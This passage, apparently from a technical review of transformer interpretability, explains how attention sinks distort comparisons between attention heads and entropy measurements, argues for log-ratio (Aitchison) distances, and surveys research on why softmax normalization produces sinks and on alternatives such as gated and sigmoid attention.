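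Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the Aitchison distance is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that has these two properties and meets three more conditions. The measure must be a proper distance, must not depend on the order of the tokens, and must obey the parallelogram law, a rule of ordinary geometry. The parallelogram law is the condition least relevant to transformers. Without it, the sum of the absolute differences between CLR values would also qualify. The proof therefore supports using log-ratios more strongly than it supports combining them as the Aitchison distance does.

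### How the sink reverses a comparison

Papamichalis and Ruane's main example has three heads, each attending to a sink and two content tokens:

| Token | Head $p$ | Head $q$ | Head $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| First content token | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Second content token | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Heads $p$ and $q$ both give the first content token four times the weight of the second, while $r$ does the opposite. Heads $p$ and $r$ give the sink the same weight.

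The next table shows whether $q$ or $r$ is closer to $p$. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two rows and is 1 if they have the same proportions. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are from their average, and Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the weights. Both are 0 for identical rows.

| Measure | Sink kept: $p$ and $q$ | Sink kept: $p$ and $r$ | Closer | Sink dropped: $p$ and $q$ | Sink dropped: $p$ and $r$ | Closer |
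|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | $r$ | 1.000 | 0.471 | $q$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.032 | 0.019 | $r$ | 0 | 0.193 | $q$ |
| Euclidean | 0.259 | 0.085 | $r$ | 0 | 0.849 | $q$ |
| Aitchison | 1.102 | 1.961 | $q$ | 0 | 1.961 | $q$ |

By the first three measures, $r$ is closer to $p$ with the sink included, and $q$ is closer without it. Because $p$ and $r$ divide only 0.10 among the other tokens, a difference of 0.20 in the sink's weight outweighs any rearrangement of that 0.10. The reversal also occurs with other numbers. When Papamichalis and Ruane kept $p$ and $r$ and drew 20,000 random alternatives to $q$, removing the sink changed which vector was closer to $p$ by cosine for 77.9% of them.

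A large sink can also make different heads look alike. Two heads could each give the sink 0.80 and spend the remaining 0.20 on entirely different tokens, yet their cosine similarity would be at least 0.94. A researcher might then conclude that one head was redundant.

The squared Aitchison distance splits exactly into a term for the content tokens and a term for the sink:

$$d_A(p,q)^2 = d_{\text{content}}(p,q)^2 + \big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2, \qquad b(p) = \sqrt{\tfrac{D-1}{D}}\,\log\frac{p_0}{g(p_1,\dots,p_{D-1})}$$

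The content distance, $d_{\text{content}}$, is the Aitchison distance after removing the sink and rescaling. The sink balance, $b$, compares the sink's weight, $p_0$, with the geometric mean of the other weights. The balance is 2.542 for both $p$ and $r$, and 1.440 for $q$. The squared distance between $p$ and $q$ is therefore 0 + 1.102², all from the sink, while the squared distance between $p$ and $r$ is 1.961² + 0, all from the content.

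The sink balance can differ between two heads even if the sink takes the same share in both. For example, if the sink gets 0.80 in each head, and the other two tokens get 0.10 each in the first but 0.19 and 0.01 in the second, the sink balance is 1.70 in the first head and 2.38 in the second. The second is higher because an uneven division lowers the geometric mean of the other two tokens' weights. To show how much attention the sink takes, it is better to report its share directly.

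The full Aitchison distance can also rank the heads differently from the content distance. If $p$ and $r$ gave the sink 0.97 instead of 0.90 and divided the rest in the same proportions, the full distance between $p$ and $q$ would be 2.15, and $r$ would become closer to $p$ than $q$ is. Only the content distance is never affected by the sink.

### Splitting entropy

A similar split works for the entropy of a row. If the sink's share is $s$ and the rescaled content weights are $\pi$, then

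$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi), \qquad H_b(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

The first term is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else. The second is the entropy of attention within the content, multiplied by the content's share of attention. For the "Paris is" row, $H_b$ is 0.500 and $H(\pi)$ is 0.562, so the total is 0.500 + 0.20 × 0.562, or 0.613.

Because of the factor $1-s$, a growing sink can lower a row's entropy even when the content tokens split their share exactly as before. Papamichalis and Ruane give two example rows, with the sink listed first: (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) and (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005). The first has lower entropy (0.233 versus 0.697), so it appears more focused. But its content attention is split evenly, while 99.9% of the second row's content attention goes to one token. When the sink is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one,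 the entropies are 0.693 and 0.008, which reverses the order. Reporting $s$ and $H(\pi)$ separately avoids the problem.

### How often verdicts change in real models

Papamichalis and Ruane tested how much the choice matters in practice on nine language models and one image classifier, ViT-B/16. They took the geometric mean of each head's attention over many texts or images. For each model, they then picked 50,000 random sets of three heads and checked whether dropping the sink changed which of two heads was closer to the third. The table shows seven of the ten models.

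| Model | Average share on the sink | Cosine verdicts changed | Jensen–Shannon | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.04 | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 42% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 46% | 44% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 45% | 44% | 47% |

Across the ten models, 17% to 47% of verdicts changed. If the verdicts with and without the sink were unrelated, about 50% would differ, so in the Llama models knowing one verdict barely helped predict the other. The rates were close to those Papamichalis and Ruane had calculated beforehand from simulated heads, differing by 4.8 percentage points on average.

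The figures are harder to interpret because a changed verdict counts the same whether the two distances were far apart or almost equal, and random sets of heads probably include many near ties. Geometric averaging also enlarges the sink, from 0.08 to 0.43 in Pythia-70M, but the rates were between 18% and 45% with ordinary averages, so the larger sink does not explain the result.

The language-model rows covered only the first 64 tokens of each text, so that all rows had the same tokens, and were rescaled to sum to one. In the three models checked, this cutoff left out about 30% to 50% of the attention. The sink's share of the complete row in Llama-3.2-1B was therefore probably between 0.50 and 0.60 instead of 0.84. Using the first 32 or 128 tokens changed the rates by no more than about two points.

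The content distance's verdicts never changed, but its definition guarantees this, and any measure that always drops the sink would do equally well. To see what log-ratios add, Papamichalis and Ruane compared the content distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence on rows without the sink. The two measures ranked pairs of heads very similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 or higher in every model, but gave different nearest neighbors for 13% to 27% of heads. When they changed the temperature of the content scores, up to 6.6% of the Jensen–Shannon verdicts changed, while none of the content-distance verdicts did. Most of the gain in stability therefore comes from separating out the sink, and log-ratios add a smaller amount.

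Researchers who use log-ratios must still decide which tokens count as sinks. Some drop only the first token, and others drop the first four. Switching between these definitions changed 1% to 18% of the conclusions drawn from the content distance and 1% to 21% of those drawn from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Researchers therefore still need to state which tokens they left out.

### A group of heads that depends on the separator

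Clark and colleagues clustered BERT's attention heads by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention rows. Papamichalis and Ruane rebuilt this analysis with 512 texts of 128 tokens, treating the classification and separator tokens as sinks. In 68 of BERT's 144 heads, most of the attention went to the separator.

With the sinks included, one cluster closely matched these 68 heads, with an overlap of 0.87 to 0.92 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either). Without the sinks, the best overlap was 0.46 to 0.49. The two sets of clusters agreed hardly better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.01 to 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical clusters.

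A single cluster of all 144 heads would also have an overlap of 0.47, since 68 divided by 144 is 0.47. The overlap is therefore no evidence that any cluster still picked out the separator heads. The content distance did no better, with overlaps of 0.47 to 0.50.

In this group, 68 heads really did give most of their attention to the separator, so "artifact", the term Papamichalis and Ruane use for the group, is too strong. Still, the group is not evidence that these heads attend to similar words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vector tends to be shortest where its weight is highest, so even a real similarity in how the heads allocate attention may matter little for what they contribute.

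### Entropy collapse during training

Attention entropy can fall sharply as a model trains. Researchers call this entropy collapse and have linked very low entropy to unstable training. The fall could mean that heads have become more selective among the content tokens, or only that the sink has grown. Papamichalis and Ruane studied saved versions of five Pythia models from different stages of training to find out which.

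The prediction before the test was that entropy would fall while the log-ratio dispersion of the content stayed roughly constant. This dispersion is the Aitchison distance between a head's content weights and an even spread. The prediction held approximately at one billion parameters but failed overall, because the dispersion changed by more than half in the three smallest models.

They then considered the entropy identity. The last column of the table gives the fraction of the fall in $H$ that a fall in content entropy does not account for, $1 - \Delta H(\pi)/\Delta H$.

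| Parameters | Fall in entropy | Change in content dispersion | Share of the fall not due to content entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.78 | 57% | 30% |
| 160 million | 1.55 | 72% | 53% |
| 410 million | 2.11 | 85% | 70% |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 16% | 95% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.01 | 42% | 79% |

In the one-billion-parameter model, content entropy changed by only 0.07 while total entropy fell by 1.58. Someone who watched only the total would probably have thought the heads were becoming much more selective among content tokens. In the smallest model, up to 70% of the fall in total entropy may have come from the content.

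These shares probably understate the role of the sink. The formula uses the full fall in content entropy, but total entropy weights content entropy by $1-s$. If the sink held half of the attention throughout, a fall of 0.6 in content entropy would lower total entropy by 0.3. The growing sink lowered total entropy mainly by shrinking $1-s$. The other term, $H_b$, rose slightly in all five models, by 0.18 to 0.29.

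The prediction may have failed partly because tiny weights strongly affect log-ratio dispersion but hardly affect entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane show that the two measures can disagree. The composition (0.800, 0.199, 0.001) has lower entropy than (0.780, 0.219, 0.001), which indicates more concentration, but also slightly lower log-ratio dispersion, which indicates more evenness. The finding that the sink drives most of the collapse in the larger models comes from the entropy identity and doesn't require log-ratios. It is also exploratory and based on a single family of models.

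### Zeros

Zero has no logarithm, so log-ratio methods cannot handle a part that is zero. Greenacre and colleagues call this perhaps the least resolved problem of the approach. Common practice is to replace each zero with a small positive number. Coenders and colleagues, who defend log-ratios, recommend also shrinking the other parts by a common factor to preserve the ratios between them.

Replacing a zero is reasonable if the true value is too small for an instrument to detect. It makes less sense if the true value is zero, as when a survey of how people spend their day includes someone who doesn't work. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) argues that replacing such zeros is not good practice, especially when there are many. The choice of number also matters, because using 0.00001 instead of 0.0000001 changes each log-ratio that involves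 the replaced zero by 4.6, more than twice the distance between $p$ and $r$ in the earlier example.

The softmax never produces an exact zero from finite scores, but a computer may round a very small weight to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Calculating the CLR directly from the scores avoids this problem because it requires no logarithm. Masked tokens, however, have a weight of exactly zero. Papamichalis and Ruane compare rows only over tokens that both queries can see, which works for an ordinary causal mask. It would work less well for sparse attention, where two queries may select blocks of text with few tokens in common.

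### Weights too small to matter

A more serious objection is that log-ratios magnify changes in weights that are positive but negligible. Take the rows (0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001) and (0.5, 0.499999, 0.000001). The third weight falls by a factor of 100, so its logarithm changes by 4.6, and the Aitchison distance between the rows is about 3.8. That is almost twice the distance between $p$ and $r$, which rank their content tokens in opposite orders. Yet if every projected value vector has length 1, switching rows changes the head's output by at most 0.0002.

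Papamichalis and Ruane reply that they are measuring attention rows in order to analyze them and do not claim that models compute with log-ratios. They also checked how much tiny weights affected their results. Pairs of tokens in which the smaller weight was below 0.000001 accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in GPT-2, and less than 1% in every other model. These shares were low partly because very small weights tended to be small in all the heads, so the differences between them largely cancelled.

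This answers the objection only for extremely small weights. In the example above, the smallest weight is exactly 0.000001, so it would not count as tiny in the check. Nor would a weight of 0.0001, although it too has almost no effect on the output unless its value vector is very long. The check also used averages over many texts and positions, which smooth out extreme values. Individual rows, like those in a typical heat map, could be much more sensitive.

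One remedy is to give each part a weight of its own, an idea that Greenacre and colleagues trace to the work of Paul Lewi. If part $j$ has the weight $c_j$, and these weights sum to one, the squared distance becomes

$$d_c(p,q)^2 = \sum_{j<k} c_j c_k \left(\log\frac{p_j}{p_k} - \log\frac{q_j}{q_k}\right)^2$$

With equal weights, the two rows in the example are 2.17 apart by this formula, which divides the usual squared distance by the number of parts. If each part's weight is its average share in the two rows, the distance falls to 0.03. But a sink would then count the most because it has the largest share, so a researcher interested in the content would have to remove the sink before choosing the weights.

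Another remedy is to raise the parts to a small power instead of taking logarithms. Zero then remains zero, and small values count for less than they would with logarithms. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) suggests that such methods may keep results close enough to consistent when parts are added or removed. Coenders and colleagues object that these methods conflict with the basic principles of the log-ratio approach.

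### Does an analysis have to be coherent?

The case for log-ratios rests largely on subcompositional coherence, the requirement that conclusions about some parts should not depend on whether others are present. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) still lists it as one of three fundamental principles, along with indifference to the total and to the order of the parts. Scealy and Welsh (2014) disagree in *Colours and cocktails*, arguing that supporters of log-ratios turned the properties of their own methods into rules for everyone else. They also argue that coherence depends on assumptions that are sometimes false, and that log-ratio methods do not fully satisfy it themselves. For example, the CLR value for "Paris" changed sign when the start marker was removed, so it depended on whether another part was present.

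Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández (2016), in *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis*, reply that coherence follows from the definition of a composition. They treat all vectors with the same proportions as one composition, so (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (30, 50, 20) are the same. Removing a part cannot change the ratios among the others, so coherence doesn't need to be a separate principle. This is correct under their definition, but the disagreement then becomes whether a researcher should ignore everything except proportions.

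*Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) takes a position between the two. It argues that coherence, where appropriate, should be required of statistical models and not of data, which usually contain errors. The softmax meets this requirement because the ratio of two weights depends only on their two scores. In a real transformer, though, adding a token to the text can change the scores of later tokens, so the ratios between their weights may change too.

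Greenacre and colleagues accept coherence as a useful ideal but argue that a method need only come close to it. In *Measuring Subcompositional Incoherence*, Greenacre had already proposed measuring how far a method falls short. The later work finds that the shortfall becomes very small in gene data with thousands of parts. Attention rows can have as many parts, but this result does not carry over to the sink, because the tests removed parts at random, which would rarely have the same effect as removing one token that holds most of the total. A fair test for attention would remove the sink.

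Whether to ignore the sink's share of attention depends on the question. The content distance ignores it, which is fine for finding which content tokens a head prefers. But the head multiplies its content mixture by $1-s$ before adding it to the output, so the sink's share matters for measuring how much those tokens contribute.

In the example with three heads, $p$ and $q$ have identical content preferences, but $q$ gives the content tokens three times as much weight. Suppose the sink's projected value vector is zero and those of the two content tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outputs are then (0.08, 0.02) for $p$, (0.24, 0.06) for $q$ and (0.02, 0.08) for $r$. The output of $p$ has the same direction as that of $q$, but its distance from $q$'s output is 0.16, compared with 0.08 from $r$'s. The content distance correctly shows that $p$ and $q$ have the same preferences, but it doesn't show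 which heads have the most similar outputs.

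## The case that softmax normalization itself creates attention sinks

Many researchers attribute attention sinks to softmax normalization. Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. During training, the head learns to put it on a token that adds little to the output. Small language models trained without normalization form almost no sinks, and a recent proof shows that softmax heads need a sink to solve a certain simple task. Normalization alone does not explain why the weight gathers on a single token, or why that token is usually the first.

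### Models trained without normalization

Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) and attributed them to the softmax. Sinks are very common. Su and colleagues report that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the explanation by training models with and without normalization. They count a head as a sink head if it gives more than 0.3 of its attention, on average, to the first token of a 64-token passage. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B are sink heads, and 91% still are when the passage consists of random tokens, so the sink does not depend on meaningful text.

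Their own models had about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, and trained on five billion tokens. With ordinary softmax attention, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps. In other versions, Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other scores:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

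They trained one sigmoid model that uses these weights unchanged and another that divides them by their sum. They also tried the function ELU plus one, which gives positive weights with no upper limit. The last column of the table shows the models' prediction error on unseen text.

| Attention weights | Sum to one | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
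| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in the division, and adding it raised the number of sink heads from almost none to more than the softmax model had. The result also held at one billion parameters, where 45.11% of heads were sink heads with softmax and 2.46% with an undivided sigmoid. The larger sigmoid model predicted text slightly worse, with a loss of 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

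To compare the models, Gu and colleagues had to convert the unnormalized weights into shares. The low figures therefore show that the first token got a small share of a head's total weight, but not how large that total was.

The fixed total seems to produce sinks only when the weights must also be positive. One variant allowed negative weights and divided them by the size of their total whenever that exceeded 1. Only 0.19% of its heads were sink heads. With negative weights, a head can cancel one token's contribution with another's, so it has less need to put weight on a harmless token. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks come "at least partially" from the way normalization makes the weights depend on one another.

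### A place to put unwanted weight

If the first token only absorbs attention weight that a head doesn't need elsewhere, an artificial token with no content should work just as well. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero, so the key competes for attention like any token but adds nothing to the output. In other models, they gave it a fixed value vector of length 1, 5 or 20.

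| Length of the extra value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No extra key | – | 18.18% |
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

When its fixed value vector was zero, the extra key completely replaced the first token as the sink. It also became a sink for four times as many heads, which suggests that many heads would put weight on a harmless token if a better one were available. As the fixed value vector got longer, attending to the extra key added more unwanted material to the output, and the sink moved back to the first token. The models' prediction error hardly changed.

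Another possible explanation is that heads use the first token to add a constant vector to their output. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a learned vector directly to each head's output, without an extra key. The share of sink heads stayed almost the same, at 17.53%, so sinks apparently form more because attention weight has to go somewhere than because the output requires a constant.

The first token's vectors are consistent with this explanation. In Llama-3-8B, its value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, which by itself would lower its scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. A dot product is the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the small angle raises the score more than the short key lowers it.

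### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models must form sinks to perform one task, whereas experiments can show only that models trained with softmax tend to form them. The task imitates the behavior of heads that researchers have observed in real models, such as one Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

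Each sequence in the task has a start marker, some ordinary tokens and one trigger token at a random position. Every token's vector has three entries that label its type, followed by content entries that are random for all tokens except the start marker, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker. Everywhere else it must output a vector of zeros.

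The table shows how softmax attention and ReLU attention can solve the task for a start marker, two ordinary tokens A and B, and a trigger. ReLU attention replaces the softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The weights are listed in token order.

| Position | Required output | Softmax weights | ReLU weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zero | about 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
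| B | Zero | about 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Trigger | Average of A, B and the trigger | about 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Ran-Milo's main theorem concerns a single softmax head. Choose any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a sequence length and a distribution for the content entries. There is then an error level $\eta$ such that, if the model's largest error on any sequence is at most $\eta$, the weight on the start marker satisfies

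$$a_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ except the trigger, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In other words, a sufficiently accurate model must put almost all its weight on the start marker whenever it has to output zero.

The proof works by contradiction. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start marker and must output zero, so the start marker's projected value vector has length at most $\eta$. Suppose that at some later position, before or after the trigger, an ordinary token $x$ has a weight of at least $\gamma$. Other tokens might cancel $x$'s contribution in a long sequence, but the model must also be accurate on very short sequences, where almost nothing can cancel it. Removing tokens from a softmax row can only raise the remaining weights, so $x$ still has a weight of at least $\gamma$ in the short sequence. For the output to be close to zero there,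 the projected value vector of $x$ must have length at most $4\eta/\gamma$.

If this happened often enough, there would be two such tokens that differ by a fixed amount in one content entry and agree in all the others. When each is placed just before a trigger, the required outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But both tokens have projected value vectors close to zero, so the actual outputs are close to multiples of the trigger's own vector. Ran-Milo chooses the content entry so that multiples of this vector cannot reproduce the required difference. If $\eta$ is small enough, at least one output must be wrong by more than $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

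The conflict arises because a head uses the same value vectors at every position. Ordinary tokens need substantial value vectors so that the head can average them at the trigger, but everywhere else the head must keep its weight off those tokens. Under softmax, it can do that only by putting the weight on the start marker.

To give ordinary tokens almost no weight, an attention head must score the start marker much higher than it scores them. Suppose every ordinary token has the same projected value vector, of length 1, and the start marker has a projected value vector of zero. Suppose also that the largest acceptable error is 0.01. With one ordinary token, the start marker needs a weight of 0.99, which requires a score 4.6 higher than the ordinary token's. With a thousand ordinary tokens, the gap must be about 11.5.

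ReLU attention doesn't have this problem. In Ran-Milo's construction, a score is 1 if the query comes from the trigger and the key comes from any token except the start marker. All other scores are 0. The head divides each weight by the number of tokens in view, excluding the start marker. Since it doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, they can all be zero at once. The construction solves the task without error and always gives the start marker zero weight.

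Models trained on 16-token sequences behaved as the theorems predict. Over 1,000 test sequences, the single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result for models with several layers is much weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink, at one or more positions other than the trigger. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found that one head in the last layer gave the start marker almost no weight, although other heads had strong sinks.

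The theorems also cover only layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. In a language model, a head does not have to output exactly zero, because other heads or later layers can cancel what it adds or leave it unused. Ran-Milo's experiments with several heads and layers added the heads' outputs to a running sum, as real transformers do, and still produced sinks, but they used the same artificial task.

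The task also requires the head to preserve every content entry of every ordinary token. The theorem applies specifically to the start marker because it is the only token in the task without content. A head in a language model, however, compresses vectors with thousands of entries into value vectors with perhaps 64 or 128, so it discards most of the content. If some ordinary tokens end up with value vectors close to zero, the head can put its weight on them instead of on a start marker. This may be why heads in BERT so often use separators and punctuation.

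Ran-Milo points out that the proof works even if the weights don't sum to exactly one, as long as their total never falls below some positive constant and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. A mechanism can therefore avoid the theorem only if it lets the total get arbitrarily close to zero or lets an added token raise an existing token's weight.

### Why the weight gathers on one token

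A head that wants to add very little could spread its weight over several tokens with short value vectors. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, explain why training tends to settle on one. They study a simplified head whose scores and value vectors can all change freely. Let $h_j$ measure how far the value vector of token $j$ points in the direction that reduces the model's error, and let $\bar h$ be the average of these numbers, weighted by attention. During training, the scores and value vectors change at rates proportional to

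$$\dot s_j \propto a_j\,(h_j-\bar h), \qquad \dot h_j \propto a_j$$

A token with a more helpful vector than average gets a higher score and therefore more weight. The extra weight makes its vector improve faster, which raises its score again. Varre and colleagues prove that in a classification task, one token eventually gets all the weight, even though many other sets of weights would do equally well. Their bound on the other tokens' weights shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. When the model instead has to match a target vector, the error vanishes before one token has all the weight, and the process stops.

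The softmax introduces the average $\bar h$ into the equation. With a sigmoid, each score changes independently of the other tokens, and Varre and colleagues did not see the same concentration. They also compared two released language models with seven billion parameters, and the one with softmax attention concentrated its attention on single tokens much more than the one with unnormalized sigmoid attention.

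Unlike Ran-Milo's account, this one does not require the head to do nothing, but the two are compatible. Suppose that at some position most tokens have value vectors that would increase the error, so $\bar h$ is negative. A token with a zero value vector is then better than average, and its score rises. The same equation therefore describes how a head could learn to use a harmless token. The account's main limitation is that the simplified head has free scores, while a real head has to compute them from queries and keys that it uses for every text.

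### Why that token is usually the first

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, show how this gives it away. Later tokens average many value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. Suppose that each value vector has length 1 and the same cosine, $\rho$, with a common direction, but is otherwise random. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

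$$\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

For the first token, the sum of squared weights and the output length are both 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten others, with $\rho = 0.6$, the output length is about 0.65. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a start marker, the average output length was 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 64 positions later. Feed-forward networks in the first two layers can detect this difference and amplify it into a very long vector with a nearly fixed direction, which later heads can easily find.

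Peng and colleagues used the sink-head measure to test whether models need the start marker to form sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the marker lowered the share of sink heads from 93.7% to 89.4%. When the first two layers were excluded, the share was about 95.4% with or without the marker. In a version of Mistral-7B, however, removing it lowered the share from 87.5% to 1.9%, so that model relies on the start marker itself. The two models recognize a sink token in different ways, but neither way explains why a head needs one. BERT and image models, which have no causal mask, also have sinks.

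Gu and colleagues also moved the sink by replacing the first two tokens of every training passage with random ones. After this change, 14.08% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 1.98% on the first. Normalization seems to cause the sink, and the training data and the mask help determine its position.

The very long vector at the first position has a few extreme entries, called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early feed-forward blocks in several Llama and Qwen models. These models rescale every vector to a standard length before each attention layer. The extreme entries dominate the rescaled vector, so the sink token looks almost the same in every text and gets almost the same key. But when Sun and colleagues changed this rescaling to suppress massive activations, the sinks remained. Massive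 activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, but sinks can form without them. Gu and colleagues' models with an extra learned key also had no massive activations.

Sun and colleagues attribute sinks mainly to the size of the attention heads and the lengths of the training texts. This is compatible with the evidence that models need normalization to form sinks at all, because both factors could affect how strongly softmax models form them. The accounts differ more on whether sinks are worth keeping, which depends on their effects.

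### Attention that can be switched off

One remedy is to add a positive constant to the softmax's denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{C+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The constant $C$ acts like an extra token with a score of $\log C$ and a value vector of zero. If the real tokens all have low scores, their weights can sum to nearly zero. The simplest version sets $C$ to 1. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, learn a separate constant for each head. Gu and colleagues' extra key with a zero value vector is more flexible, because the size of the added term depends on the query.

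Sigmoid attention removes the shared denominator, so the attention weights can add up to as much as the number of tokens in view. A head's output may therefore grow with the length of the text unless the model compensates.

Gated attention keeps the softmax but scales each head's output afterward. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each entry of that output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model calculates from the current token's vector. Numbers close to zero nearly remove the output of a head that has nothing to add. In the paper's experiments, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses this design.

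A gate and a sink with a zero value vector both scale down the contribution of the content tokens, but the gate does it directly. Ran-Milo therefore expects that penalizing attention to the start marker, without giving the head another way to switch off, may harm the model or just move the sink elsewhere.

### Reading a heat map without a fixed total

In the "Paris is" example, the exponentials of the scores were 16 for the start marker, 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "is". Suppose the denominator also includes a constant of 16, and the start marker's exponential is now negligible. "Paris" and "is" still get weights of 0.15 and 0.05, but the row now adds up to 0.20, and no token receives the remaining 0.80.

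If both scores rise by 5, the weights become 0.73 and 0.24. An ordinary softmax would give 0.75 and 0.25 both before and after the rise. The constant therefore removes shift invariance, and a low row total now means that the query matched nothing well. A plotting program that rescales every row to sum to one would discard this information.

Each weight still depends on the others, as in an ordinary softmax. The visible weights sum to one when the missing share is counted as an extra part, so comparisons across prompts need as much care as before.

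| Design | Total of a row | Does another token's score change this token's weight? | Sign that a head is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exactly 1 | Yes | Most weight on a sink |
| Softmax with an added constant | Less than 1 | Yes | A low total |
| Sigmoid | From 0 to the number of tokens | No | A low total |
| Softmax with a gate | Exactly 1 | Yes | A gate near zero |

Gated attention is the easiest to misread, because its heat maps look like those of an ordinary model without a sink. Suppose one head gives "Paris" a weight of 0.60 and has a gate of 0.02, while another gives it 0.10 and has a gate of 0.90. If each gate is a single number, the effective weights are 0.012 and 0.09, so the second head's is larger even though its spot on the map is fainter. A map of a gated model should therefore show the weights multiplied by the gate. If each entry of the output has its own gate,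 no single number can replace the weight, and the analyst has to compare the vectors themselves.

An attention map of the text can also mislead when a model has an extra key, because the map won't show a sink on that key. In Gu and colleagues' version where the extra key has a zero value vector, no head had a sink on the first token, but 73% of heads had one on the extra key.

### A sink in the average

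Most published attention measurements still come from ordinary softmax models, where a single sink token can distort an average. Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance by averaging the weight on the token exactly 5, 10, 15 and so on places before the query, over all layers and heads. In GPT-2, the average was 91% lower at a distance of 95 tokens than at 5, but only 15% lower at 100, a ninefold jump in five tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, attention fell by more than 80% between 5 and 95, but at 100 it was 3.7 and 2.6 times as high as at 5, respectively.

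The curve rises at a distance of 100 tokens because, at exactly this distance, Dangal and Shakya's sampling meant that the token being measured could be the first in the text. Even a few such cases are enough to raise the average. If the first token receives half of the attention and makes up one in 50 of the measured positions, it adds 0.01 to the average, about six times GPT-2's entire average at a distance of 95. Someone looking only at the curve might conclude that the models attend especially to tokens 100 places back. Dangal and Shakya recognized the sink and left this distance out of their analysis.

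## Output probabilities and logit differences as evidence of what a model favours

A model's probability for an answer can rise because the answer's own logit went up or because the logits of other outputs went down. Researchers who want to know which parts of a model support an answer therefore often report a logit difference, which is the gap between the logits of two possible outputs and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A logit difference removes the influence of the rest of the vocabulary, but it doesn't show which of the two logits moved. The probability itself is the right measure of how often a model will give an answer.

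### How a probability can rise while its logit stays the same

Suppose a model chooses among three outputs, A, B and "other", with logits of 2, 2 and 0.

| Change | Logits (A, B, other) | P(A) | P(B) | P(other) | Logit of A minus logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0 |
| B falls to 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 |
| A rises to 3.43 | 3.43, 2, 0 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.43 |

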